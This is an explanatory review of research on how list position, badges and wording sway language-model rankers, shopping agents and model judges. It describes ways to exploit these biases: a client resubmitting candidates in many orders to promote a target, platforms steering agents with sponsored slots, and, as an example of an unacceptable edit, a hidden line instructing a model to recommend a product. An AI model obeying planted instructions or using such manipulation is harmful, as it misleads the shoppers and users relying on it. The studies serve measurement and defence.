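# Gaming language-model rankings and recommendations through position and presentation effects

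## How a language model ranks, recommends or judges, and where presentation enters

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are increasingly used to choose between items. In AI search, a system retrieves web pages and has a model write an answer that cites only some of them. A shopping agent selects a product for a user and may also buy it. A model judge scores or compares submissions, such as job applications, research papers or other models' answers. These choices can depend on features that are weak evidence of an item's quality, such as its place in a list, the length of its description or a mention of an award. Because being picked benefits whoever offers the item, publishers and sellers have an interest in learning which features influence the model. Since late 2023, editing content so that AI search systems cite or recommend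 it more has been called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recommenders in which the language model itself produces the recommendation from those in which it only assists a conventional algorithm, for example by turning item descriptions into numerical features. A seller's wording can influence either kind of system, but it does so most directly when the model that reads the description also chooses the item.

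### From a question to an answer

When a user asks an assistant "which office lamp should I buy?", the assistant may or may not search the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a July survey of 45 studies, treats the process as a chain of stages, each with some randomness, starting with the decision whether to search. If the assistant does not search, it answers from what the model learned in training, so an edit that a lamp seller made this morning cannot affect the answer.

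If the assistant searches, it may send several queries in place of the one the user typed. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners and gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

Retrieval, the step that selects which documents or products the model will see, then cuts a large index down to a short list. Retrieval has to use little computation, so a more capable model that uses more, called a reranker, often reorders the list afterwards. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) traces this two-stage design in recommender systems to limits on computation and on how much text a model can take in at once. If retrieval misses a seller's lamp, the model cannot recommend it, however attractive the listing.

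The system next writes the surviving candidates into the model's prompt one after another, which puts them in an order even if nobody intended one. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) note that the candidates form an unordered set, while the model processes an ordered sequence. In the usual design, the model interprets each word using only the words before it, and also receives a signal for each word's position. Two prompts that list the same four lamps in different orders are therefore different inputs. The model then writes its answer from the prompt, with a recommendation and perhaps some links.

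Martinez puts the stages together in a simple identity:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved, given a search) × Pr(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the assistant searches for half of all lamp questions, retrieval finds a certain page in a fifth of those searches, and the model cites the page half the time it is retrieved. The page then appears in 5% of answers. A rewrite that doubles the chance of citation after retrieval raises this to 10%, but if it also halves the chance of retrieval, the figure stays at 5%.

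Commercial assistants also use other inputs. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists structured data such as price and description, other third-party content, the company's safety and product policies, and responses that ChatGPT generates before it considers any new search results. Information about a brand already in the model can therefore affect the results alongside retrieved content. The user's saved preferences also affect them.

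Researchers who want to isolate the choice itself remove most of this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight listings in two rows of four. Office lamps are one of its eight product categories. They tell the model that the shopper has stated no particular requirements and ask it to select one product that would suit a typical person. Another version replaces the web page with a ranked list of the same products as plain data. The vague request is realistic. Because the shopper names no budget or style, several lamps are about equally defensible, and a small difference in position or presentation can then decide which one the model selects.

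### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise selection

Suppose retrieval returns four lamps, A to D. A system can present them to the model in three ways, which *Re³Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by how many candidates the model compares at once. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) reprints typical prompts for each, which were written for text passages but are easy to adapt to lamps.

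In pointwise selection, the model evaluates one lamp at a time. The prompt contains the request and the description of lamp A, and the model returns either a yes or no on whether A meets the request, or a score. Four lamps take four calls, and the system sorts them by the result. Because the other lamps are absent from the prompt, lamp A's score cannot depend on its place among them, nor can it reflect that B is the same lamp at a lower price.

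In pairwise selection, the model sees two lamps and picks the better one. Four lamps make six pairs, and the system turns the six verdicts into a ranking, for instance by counting wins. One lamp in each pair has to come first, so a carefully designed system runs every pair in both orders, which takes twelve calls. Fifty lamps make 1,225 pairs, though a sorting procedure can skip some of them.

In listwise selection, the model receives all four lamps in one prompt, each with a number, and returns a full ranking, such as C, A, D, B. This takes only one call and lets the model compare every lamp with every other. However, the prompt is longer, and order has the most room to affect the result because four lamps can be listed in 24 ways. An assistant that reads a page of results and names one winner is also doing listwise selection, though it reports only its top choice.

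*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that model judges come in the same three forms. A pairwise judge can often declare a tie, which is the correct verdict when two answers differ only in formatting. Pointwise judging still involves order when the prompt includes a rubric, because the rubric lists the possible scores and their descriptions in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) therefore treats rubric-based scoring as a multiple-choice question.

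### Who controls which input

The platform hosting the listings decides which ones appear, in what order, and with which badges. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat position and tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" as factors the platform controls, and study them separately from a listing's price, rating and number of reviews. An assistant can also add its own labels. OpenAI says that ChatGPT generates tags like "Budget-friendly" and "Most popular" from the information available to it, and that they are not verified statements.

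The seller writes the product text that the model reads. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, the specification for merchants who send their catalogue directly to the company, requires a title, description, price and stock status for each item, and calls for a factual description of at most about 5,000 characters. Merchants may also supply the number of reviews and the average star rating, and OpenAI states that it does not verify reviews and ratings. A popularity cue, meaning a statement that many others chose or liked the item, can therefore come from the party with the most to gain by inflating it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's shopping research feature also reads retailers' product pages directly, so the seller's prose reaches the model there too.

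A client can also control the order of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues consider a ranking service that takes an ordered list of candidates from a client and returns a ranking. The client cannot change the descriptions or the model, but it can shuffle the list and send it again. A lamp seller on an ordinary marketplace, by contrast, can freely lengthen the lamp's description but cannot directly control where the lamp appears.

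Whoever runs a model judge sets the order of the submissions and writes the rubric, while the author of a submission controls only the submission. Shoppers can also influence recommendations through their requests. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT focuses more on price when a shopper states a budget of $30.

### What counts as a presentation effect

A presentation effect is a change in a model's choice caused by how or where an item is shown, with the item's merit held fixed. Examples include position bias, a tendency to favour items because of their place in the input, and verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer text whether or not it contains more information.

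The difficult part of the definition is holding merit fixed, which experimenters do in several ways. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, take pairs of answers with the same content and add citation-like decoration to one answer in each pair. They subtract the plain version's win rate from the decorated version's. If the decorated answers win 50 comparisons out of 100, lose 20 and tie 30, the effect is +30 percentage points. A judge that ignored the decoration would show an effect of zero.

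Allouah and colleagues shuffle products and badges at random and fit a statistical model of choice, in which each product j on the page has a score:

U(j) = position + badges + price + rating + number of reviews + the product's own appeal + chance

The researchers estimate a weight for each observed feature from the model's choices. The probability that the shopping agent picks product j is exp(U(j)) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all the products shown, where U now leaves out the chance term. The term for the product's own appeal holds merit fixed by accounting for whatever makes one lamp more attractive than another regardless of position, so the position and badge terms measure only the effects of position and badges.

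Studies report such effects in percentage points or as odds ratios. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines odds as the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. If a badge raises a lamp's share of choices from 25% to 50%, the gain is 25 percentage points, and the odds rise from 1/3 to 1, so the odds ratio is 3. The lamp is only twice as likely to be chosen, and *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns against the common mistake of reading the ratio as "three times more likely".

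Two other ways to get the model to choose an item fall outside the definition. One is to improve the item, as when a seller fits a lamp with a better bulb or cuts its price, and the model should respond to that. The other is to add relevant information, such as a price that was missing from the page. The lamp is unchanged, but any sensible buyer would also respond to the new information. Other cases are harder to classify. A description twice as long may contain new facts, padding, or both, so an experiment that lengthens text without controlling for content cannot show whether the model responded to the information or to the length.

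Merit also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues point out that a source label is only presentation when the sole question is whether an answer is correct, but is part of the answer's quality when the user needs to trace its evidence. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues count dependence on input order as unintended unless order is meant to be an input. If a model's input includes the fact that a shop sorted its lamps by customer satisfaction, a lamp's position is evidence of its merit, unlike in a shuffled list.

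Many presentation effects are the machine counterpart of nudges, an idea from behavioural economics. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), drawing on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, describes nudges as the parts of a decision environment that shift people's behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. A standard example is quoting a treatment's survival rate instead of its mortality rate, which carries the same information. The subject also includes an invented award for a lamp, which is not a nudge in any ordinary sense but can change the choice without changing the lamp.

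Presentation effects differ from prompt injection because they work through text or placement that gives the model no instructions. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as hiding hostile instructions in the content that an agent processes, and contrasts it with nudges, which agents meet in the ordinary course of a task. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the security organisation OWASP, defines it more broadly to include prompts that alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether or not a human could see them. Read loosely, that definition could include a flattering product description, so the narrower one is more useful for separating the two subjects.

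### Four tests for an edit

Whether a change in the model's choice is a presentation effect is a separate question from whether the edit behind it was acceptable. Martinez proposes four tests of acceptability, and an edit must pass all of them. First, the facts and qualifications in the text must remain true. Second, statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable. Third, the document must inform the user and contain no hidden commands to the model. Fourth, the commercial interest must be disclosed, and competitors must not be disparaged with fabricated claims. Platforms and legislators have their own rules, which may differ.

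Three edits to the page for lamp B fare as follows.

| Edit | Meaning preserved | Evidence authentic | No commands to the model | Interest disclosed, rivals treated fairly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the true price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the seller's own page |
| Inventing a design award | No | No | Yes | Yes, on the seller's own page |
| Planting a hidden line that tells the model to recommend lamp B | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |

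The true price passes, and any gain comes from supplying a missing fact. It would fail on disclosure if the seller put it in a paid review that appeared independent. The invented award contains no command, so a filter that looks only for instructions would miss it. Putting the award on a fluent, well-organised page would not make it more acceptable. The planted line fails even if every factual statement around it is true and lamp B is the best of the four.

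Martinez designed the tests for changes to a document, and they work poorly for changes in order. A client that resubmits the same four lamps in different orders until the model ranks B first has altered no fact, invented no evidence and given the model no command. Only the requirement to disclose a commercial interest is relevant to what the client did.

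## How position in a list changes a model's choice

An ideal model choosing among four lamps would pick the same one in all 24 possible orders, but real models often don't. Resubmitting the same lamps in a new order can therefore change the winner. This happens partly because of how the models are designed and partly because of what they learn from training data.

### Why order affects a model at all

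Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token by mixing in information from other tokens. In the usual design, called causal attention, each token takes in information only from earlier tokens. If lamp A comes first, its description can affect how the model represents lamps B, C and D, but not the reverse.

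The asymmetry grows with depth because an early token influences the end of the prompt both directly and through every later token that has already taken in information from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if nothing counteracts causal attention, influence converges exponentially on the first token as the number of layers grows.

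*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyzes the simplest case, an untrained model in which each token averages equally over itself and all earlier tokens. For a four-token prompt, the table gives each token's share of influence on the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
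| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, half of each token bypassing attention | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

The bottom row adds residual connections, a standard component that carries each token's own representation past the attention step unchanged. These connections restore the last token's influence, while the first token keeps an advantage over the two in the middle, so the pattern is U-shaped. Chowdhury measured the same shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and in untrained versions of GPT-2.

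Researchers observed the U-shape in models' behaviour before they could derive it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved the document containing an answer to different places in a long prompt. They found that GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time did best when the document was near the beginning or the end, and called this pattern "lost in the middle".

Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text, also affect how much influence it has. One common kind, ALiBi, lowers the attention from one token to another in proportion to the distance between them. Another, RoPE, rotates each token's numerical representation by an angle that depends on its position, which can have a similar but weaker effect. Wu and colleagues calculate that, in a model with t layers and a distance penalty of m per token, influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. A stronger penalty moves the peak towards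 recent tokens, and more layers move it towards the start of the text.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of causal attention, which favours early tokens, with those of residual connections and position encodings, which favour recent ones. Across 30 combinations of trained models and datasets, the average gap between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 under this theory and 0.62 under an attention-only theory, where zero is a perfect match. Chowdhury found that removing RoPE, a position encoding, made almost no difference, but that test used an untrained model.

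Training also affects which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start, and deeper networks did so more strongly. When the match was only at the start or the end, networks with position encodings developed the U-shape. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its title with the 2023 work, interprets the pattern as a reasonable adaptation to training tasks, some of which need recent information and others information from anywhere in the text. Attention cannot be the whole explanation, because *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports U-shaped recall in Falcon Mamba 7B, a model built without attention.

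These theories describe how much a token influences the output, not whether that influence makes the model more likely to choose the item. If lamp A's description mentions a flickering bulb, extra influence could make the model less likely to choose lamp A. The theories explain why order affects the answer, but predicting which position the model will favor requires experiments on actual choices.

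### Eight identical products on a page

Allouah and colleagues ran such an experiment in ACES, their mock shop with two rows of four products. They generated 500 pages for each product category, shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings and review counts. Their choice formula has one position term for the top row and one for each of the first three columns. The bottom-right slot is the baseline, with a position value of zero.

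For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimates are +1.224 for the top row, −0.297 for the first column, +0.557 for the second and +0.416 for the third. If all eight products are identical, everything else in the formula cancels, and each slot's weight is the exponential of its position terms:

- bottom right: exp(0) = 1
- top left: exp(1.224 − 0.297) = 2.53
- top row, second column: exp(1.224 + 0.557) = 5.94

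The eight weights add up to 22.02. Dividing each weight by that total gives the bottom-right product 4.5% of choices, the top-left product 11.5%, and the product in the second column of the top row 27%. Without position bias, every slot would get 12.5%. The remaining columns below show the same calculation for the other two models.

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
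| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favour the top row, but their column preferences differ. GPT-4.1 gives the top-left corner three times an equal share of its choices, while Claude Sonnet 4 gives it slightly less than an equal share.

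The formula also includes price, so the researchers can express a slot's value as a price increase. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top-row term divided by the size of the price term is 1.224/1.623, or 0.754, and exp(0.754) is 2.13. A seller whose lamp moved from the bottom row to the top could therefore charge 113% more without the model becoming less likely to choose it than before the move. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

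These preferences can change without warning. During the study, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row term went from −0.071 to +0.586, so the model went from slightly favouring the bottom row to clearly favouring the top. The most frequently chosen office lamp also changed, although the catalogue was the same. The released model then kept changing, although its name stayed the same, and its top-row term rose from 0.344 in August 2025 to 0.659 in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 changed very little over the same weeks.

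Position effects persisted when the models received the products as a plain-data list instead of a screenshot, but the pattern changed. Claude Sonnet 4 no longer favoured the second position. Its choices declined almost steadily down the list, from about 30% for the first of eight identical products to 4% for the last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, with smaller peaks at the third and fifth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The favoured position therefore depends on both the model and the format. Telling the models not to be influenced by position reduced the effects but did not remove them.

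### The price of first place among five hotels

The ACES models date from 2025. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, June 2026) audits a wider and partly newer group of twelve, from small open models to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers asked each model to recommend one of five invented hotels, 3,024 times in the main experiment. They randomised each hotel's place in the list, guest rating, number and recency of reviews, price, chain membership, eco-certification and replies to reviews. Two of the three authors work for a hospitality company, which also supplied the computing resources.

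On average, the twelve models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second than when it was listed first, 2.4 points less often when it was third, 3.6 when it was fourth and 3.7 when it was fifth. By comparison, raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the recommendation rate by 31.6 points.

The paper estimates the dollar value of first place by comparing its effect with that of the nightly rate. A hotel lost 30 points when its rate rose from $129 to $249, or about a quarter of a point per dollar. First place added 2.9 points compared with the average of the other four slots, equivalent to lowering the rate by about $12 a night. For the business traveller, one of three customer types in the prompts, first place was worth almost $19 a night.

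The advantage of first place varied widely between models. It was about 26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while most of the others were nearly neutral. If the twelve models count about equally, Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for roughly two of the 2.9 points in the average, and the other eleven average less than one point. The figure of $12 a night is therefore too high for a hotel whose customers use one of the neutral assistants, and far too low for one whose customers use Gemini 2.0 Flash.

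Each model's output included a reason for its recommendation, but no more than 0.7% of these reasons mentioned list position, so reading them would not have revealed the effect of position.

### The swap test for pairwise judges

A simple check for position bias in a model that judges two answers, X and Y, is to run the comparison twice, once with X first and once with Y first. A judge that responds only to content gives the same verdict both times, whether X, Y or a tie. A judge that picks whichever answer came first chooses X in one run and Y in the other. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip.

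*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) applies a common rule, which keeps the verdict if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and otherwise records a tie. This doubles the number of runs and can discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is clearly better but the other has superficial attractions, the rule cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 76.0% and GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3%. If a judge chooses correctly in only one order, the rule records a tie, which the benchmark counts as an error.

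Some of the second runs may be avoidable. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four judges as they compared each pair in one order. The classifier could predict which verdicts on unseen pairs would flip when the order was reversed.

Measurements from 2026 vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges in both orders and found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. When Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers, the win shares of the first and second slots never differed by more than four points. By contrast, eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has judges compare chatbot answers containing advertisements, gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4% of the time when the order was swapped. The most consistent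 judge did so 24.4% of the time.

The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries and examined the cases in which order changed the outcome. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 such cases, it chose the second summary in both orders in 794 and the first in both orders in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent cases and a weaker preference for the second, by 68 to 38. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction that always penalised the first position would therefore reduce GPT-4o-mini's bias on those questions but increase it when the model compares summaries.

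Running both orders and averaging the results cancels out a model's lean towards one position, but even a weak position habit still pulls the average towards 50%. A model that always picks the first text will choose each text exactly half the time over both orders, and so appears indifferent between them even if it never weighed their content. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 sets of choices in which models compared human-written with model-written text. The rate of picking the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across the sets. When Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions it had written with human ones, order decided its choice on 72% of the items. The model-written text won 83% of the items where the choice was the same in both orders, but only 63% of all trials.

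### When a whole ranking changes

A listwise ranker orders every candidate, so input position can affect the rest of the ranking as well as the top choice. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three open models rank the same films or books, presented in 20 different orders. They read each ranking from the model's token probabilities instead of sampling text, so identical inputs always gave identical rankings, and any variation came from the order of the candidates.

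The first test measured how often the model ranked one film above another when each stood near the beginning, middle or end of the input. On a scale from 0 to 1, that frequency differed by an average of 0.39 to 0.54 between the most and least favourable placements. This measure probably overstates the effect of position, because the 20 input orders were spread over nine combinations of placements, leaving only about two rankings for each.

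Agreement between complete rankings is a steadier measure. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of all pairs. With 25 candidates, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. A list of 25 contains 300 pairs, so the rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on roughly 45 to 63 of them. The three models have only three to seven billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

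A ranker can also be inconsistent without favouring any slot on average. With films, Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to put early candidates in its top five than late ones, the reverse of the usual first-place advantage. The correction method STELLA made the chances much more equal across slots, but agreement between rankings fell from 0.64 to 0.12. Both can happen together because a ranker that ordered films at random would give every slot the same chance and still return a new ranking each time. An audit that checks only whether early slots win too often would miss this inconsistency, and a client who can resubmit the list could still exploit it.

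### Why studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. A judge that flips towards the first answer as often as towards the second has no net lean, even if many of its verdicts depend on order. Soumik found almost no net lean with identical answers, but under the swap rule, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on ordinary answers were ties. Some of these were presumably genuine ties, but a more demanding prompt cut the figure to 12.5%, largely because the verdicts in the two orders agreed more often.

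The effect of position also depends heavily on the quality gap, meaning how much better the best candidate is than the one in question. With Claude Sonnet 4, the ACES formula multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 when it moves to the top row and nothing else on the page changes. A lamp with a 50% share would rise to 77%, while one at 95% would rise only to 98.5% and a poor one at 1% only to 3.3%. The ACES percentages in the table assume identical products, for which position matters most. The hotels differed by up to $120 a night and 0.8 rating points, so close calls were rarer, which explains part of the contrast between the two studies.

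Other experiments fit this explanation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested AI shoppers choosing between two products in 14,976 trials. They chose the first product 56.3% of the time overall, and about 65% of the time when the other signals were weak. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges that its own swap test could have missed a position effect because it used answers from two models of clearly different strength. A steady preference for the better model could have hidden an effect that would appear between closely matched answers.

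Longer lists tend to increase the bias. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 candidates and found that the models' picks concentrated more on early positions as the list grew, most strongly in smaller models. The pattern remained when the index numbers were reversed, so the models were responding to the order itself and not to the low numbers. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) reached a similar result with images. Even when arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D, a Qwen model chose the first image 51.8% of the time, against 27.8% expected by chance.

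Much of the remaining variation in position bias comes from differences between models. *Reliability without Validity* finds less position bias in frontier and reasoning models than in small or cheap ones. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, being listed first was worth a price difference of at most 3.2% to the price-sensitive models, 14% to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% to Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon's Nova Micro, which largely ignored price. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose almost evenly across positions when picking songs from randomly ordered lists.

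A model's position bias in one task is a poor guide to its bias in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned heavily towards the second summary in *BayesJudge*. It was also tested in the hotel audit, but the only model singled out there for a large position effect was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks differ in content, number of options and output format, and no study has yet varied these one at a time across the same models.

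Finally, the type of outcome measured can make the effect of position look larger or smaller. A judge that may declare a tie can avoid favouring either slot, whereas a shopping agent told to buy one lamp must choose even when several are equally good. Counting which source an answer cites first produces the most lopsided results. An answer that uses two web pages in the order it received them will always cite the first page first. This is counted as a position effect every time, even though the second page also gets a link, while a lamp that isn't bought gets nothing.

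## Exploiting the order of candidates, and building rankers that ignore it

A candidate's position can decide a close choice, so a good position is worth acquiring. A seller can rank higher in the search that feeds the model, pay for placement, or answer a request before its rivals do. A platform can order the items to benefit itself. A client of a ranking service may be able to submit the same candidates in many orders and keep the ranking it prefers.

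### Routes to a favourable position

Retrieval usually lists the best match first, so a page that ranks higher in search also appears earlier in the prompt. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, moved the relevant passage through 20 input positions and found that existing rerankers did worse when it came late. They attribute part of this to training data that mostly places relevant passages near the top, which can teach a model to favour early positions. When a reranker omits passages from its answer, systems commonly append them in their original search order, which may add to the problem.

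A seller can also gain by responding quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulates markets where businesses send proposals to a customer's AI assistant, found a 10- to 30-fold advantage for whoever responded first, much larger than the effect of order in the search results. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most widely when hiring contractors, but even then it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

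Shopping agents tend to mark down listings tagged "Sponsored", and this penalty can outweigh the benefit of a paid slot. Estimates by Allouah and colleagues show that the net effect depends on the model. If the seller of a bottom-row lamp that wins 10% of choices buys a top-row slot, the tagged lamp's share rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the plain-data version of the shop, GPT-4.1 penalises the tag far more heavily. A lamp that paid to move from last place to first would fall from 10% to 5% with GPT-4.1, but rise to 30% with Claude Sonnet 4.

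Newer agents that browse a whole shop are also vulnerable. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents requests that each had a single best product. In the general-retail shop, GPT-5.6-Sol on a low reasoning setting bought that product 100% of the time when the marketplace was neutral. Sponsored placement of other products cut this to 63.3%, and a search ranking that favoured the platform's preferred products cut it to 75%.

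Being seen more often explains only part of this. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top. The agents opened its page in 45 of 60 episodes before the move and in all 60 after it, but purchases rose from 0 to 48.

In a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol on a high reasoning setting found the best product in 90% of neutral episodes but in none of the 50 episodes where the marketplace steered it. All 50 failures ended on the first page, and an agent that stops there can buy only what the platform puts on that page. Position was not the only influence, because the steered version of the shop also used hidden costs, badges and other tactics.

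### Searching for a favourable order

Zhang and colleagues tested a more direct method for a client that can reorder the list. Each trial has 25 candidates for one user, drawn from MovieLens film ratings or Amazon book or fashion reviews. The attacker picks a target the user did not later rate, submits the candidates in up to 50 random orders, and keeps the order that ranks the target highest.

The measure of success, promo@k, is the share of targets that normally rank outside the top k but get into it under at least one of the orders tried:

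promo@k = (1/N) × Σ 1[ r̄(i) ≥ k > r*(i) ]

N is the number of targets, r̄(i) is target i's average rank over all 50 orders, and r*(i) is its best rank in the orders the attacker tried. The term 1[…] equals 1 when both inequalities hold and 0 otherwise. Ranks start at 0, so the top five are ranks 0 to 4. Suppose there are four targets, with invented ranks:

| Target | Average rank | Best rank found | Counts towards promo@5 |
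|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 9.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Film B | 12.0 | 6 | No, it never reaches the top five |
| Film C | 3.8 | 1 | No, it is usually in the top five anyway |
| Film D | 5.5 | 4 | Yes |

Promo@5 is 2/4, or 0.5. It measures how often promotions succeed, not how far each film moves, so film D counts as much as film A although it moved far less.

The main test case, or anchor, was a Llama model with three billion parameters ranking films. Its promo@5 with fifty orders was 0.12, or 36 of 300 targets. A single random order achieved 0.023, five orders 0.067 and twenty 0.103, so a client can get more than half the benefit of fifty orders by trying five. Moving a film to a favourable slot improved its rank by 1.86 places on average, while a simple text edit, adding the user's favourite genre to the film's description, improved it by 0.33.

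Across eight models, promo@5 ranged from about 0.10 to 0.15 for films, 0.23 to 0.39 for fashion and 0.43 to 0.57 for books. It did not fall steadily with model size. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the highest figure for books, and the 14-billion version was only slightly less exploitable than the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The comparison included no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about frontier models.

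The kind of catalogue mattered more than the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position has more influence when the content gives weaker evidence of what the user wants, as with the sparse Amazon data. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the models ranked fashion less accurately than books but were harder to exploit on fashion.

An operator can estimate the risk without running the attack by shuffling some lists at random and checking how well the resulting rankings agree. Across the 24 combinations of model and catalogue, agreement correlated at −0.97 with promo@5. Among the eight models ranking films, the correlation was only −0.54, which is weak evidence with so few models. The check is therefore more useful for identifying a risky catalogue than for choosing between similar models.

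### How often an attacker controls the order

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is better suited to ranking services where clients supply the order of candidates than to systems that assemble the list hidden from users. A seller on an ordinary marketplace can try to rank higher in search or buy a slot, but each attempt takes time or money, and competitors are doing the same.

Even a client with full control may have little reason to search for a favorable order, because if it displays the results itself, it can move an item up after the ranking comes back. The search becomes useful when other people treat the ranking as the service's own, for example if a shop advertises that an independent model chose its top five products. The shop could then show a genuine output of the service after selecting the input order that produced it.

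Platforms are the more important case, since they set the order for every shopper and often earn money from it.

### When platforms and sellers both learn

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that each learn, by trial and error, how to profit from a biased shopping agent. The platform chooses how much weight its ranking gives to sellers' bids versus quality, who gets a badge, and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers choose how much to bid and how aggressively to reword their descriptions. The sellers never communicate with the platform, although the learning rule uses recent average bids and rewording.

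The shopper in the simulation is a formula and not a language model. It gives each product the score

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

and turns scores into choice probabilities as the ACES formula does. A place in the top three earns a bonus of 0.90, first place a further 0.40 and a badge 1.20. Rewording adds up to 1.50, with more effect in prominent positions. Affonso set the position bonuses partly from the ACES finding that Claude Sonnet 4 made 77% of its choices from the top row.

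Consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and the sellers neither bid nor reworded anything. Surplus fell by 27% when only the platform learned. It rose by 9.6% when only the sellers learned, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could spend more on promotion. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than twice the 17.4% expected from adding the separate effects. Affonso calls this tacit collusion because the two sides harm the shopper together without any agreement.

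The platform's ranking rule largely determined whether the sellers' tactics did harm. Learning by sellers helped shoppers slightly when bids had a weight of two-thirds or less, but cut surplus by 69% when the ranking was based entirely on bids. Affonso describes this as a binary switch, but tested no weight between 0.67 and 1, so the change could be more gradual.

A bigger problem is that quality barely affects the simulated shopper's choices. The published values imply that the best and worst products differ by only 0.054 in score before bonuses, while first place adds 1.30. A shopper with the same formula but no bonuses would choose almost at random and get a surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 left after both sides have exploited the biased shopper. Shoppers do well in the baseline because the platform puts the best product where the agent is most likely to choose it. The simulation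 is therefore stronger evidence that agents that rely on ranking need an honest one than that removing position bias alone would help consumers.

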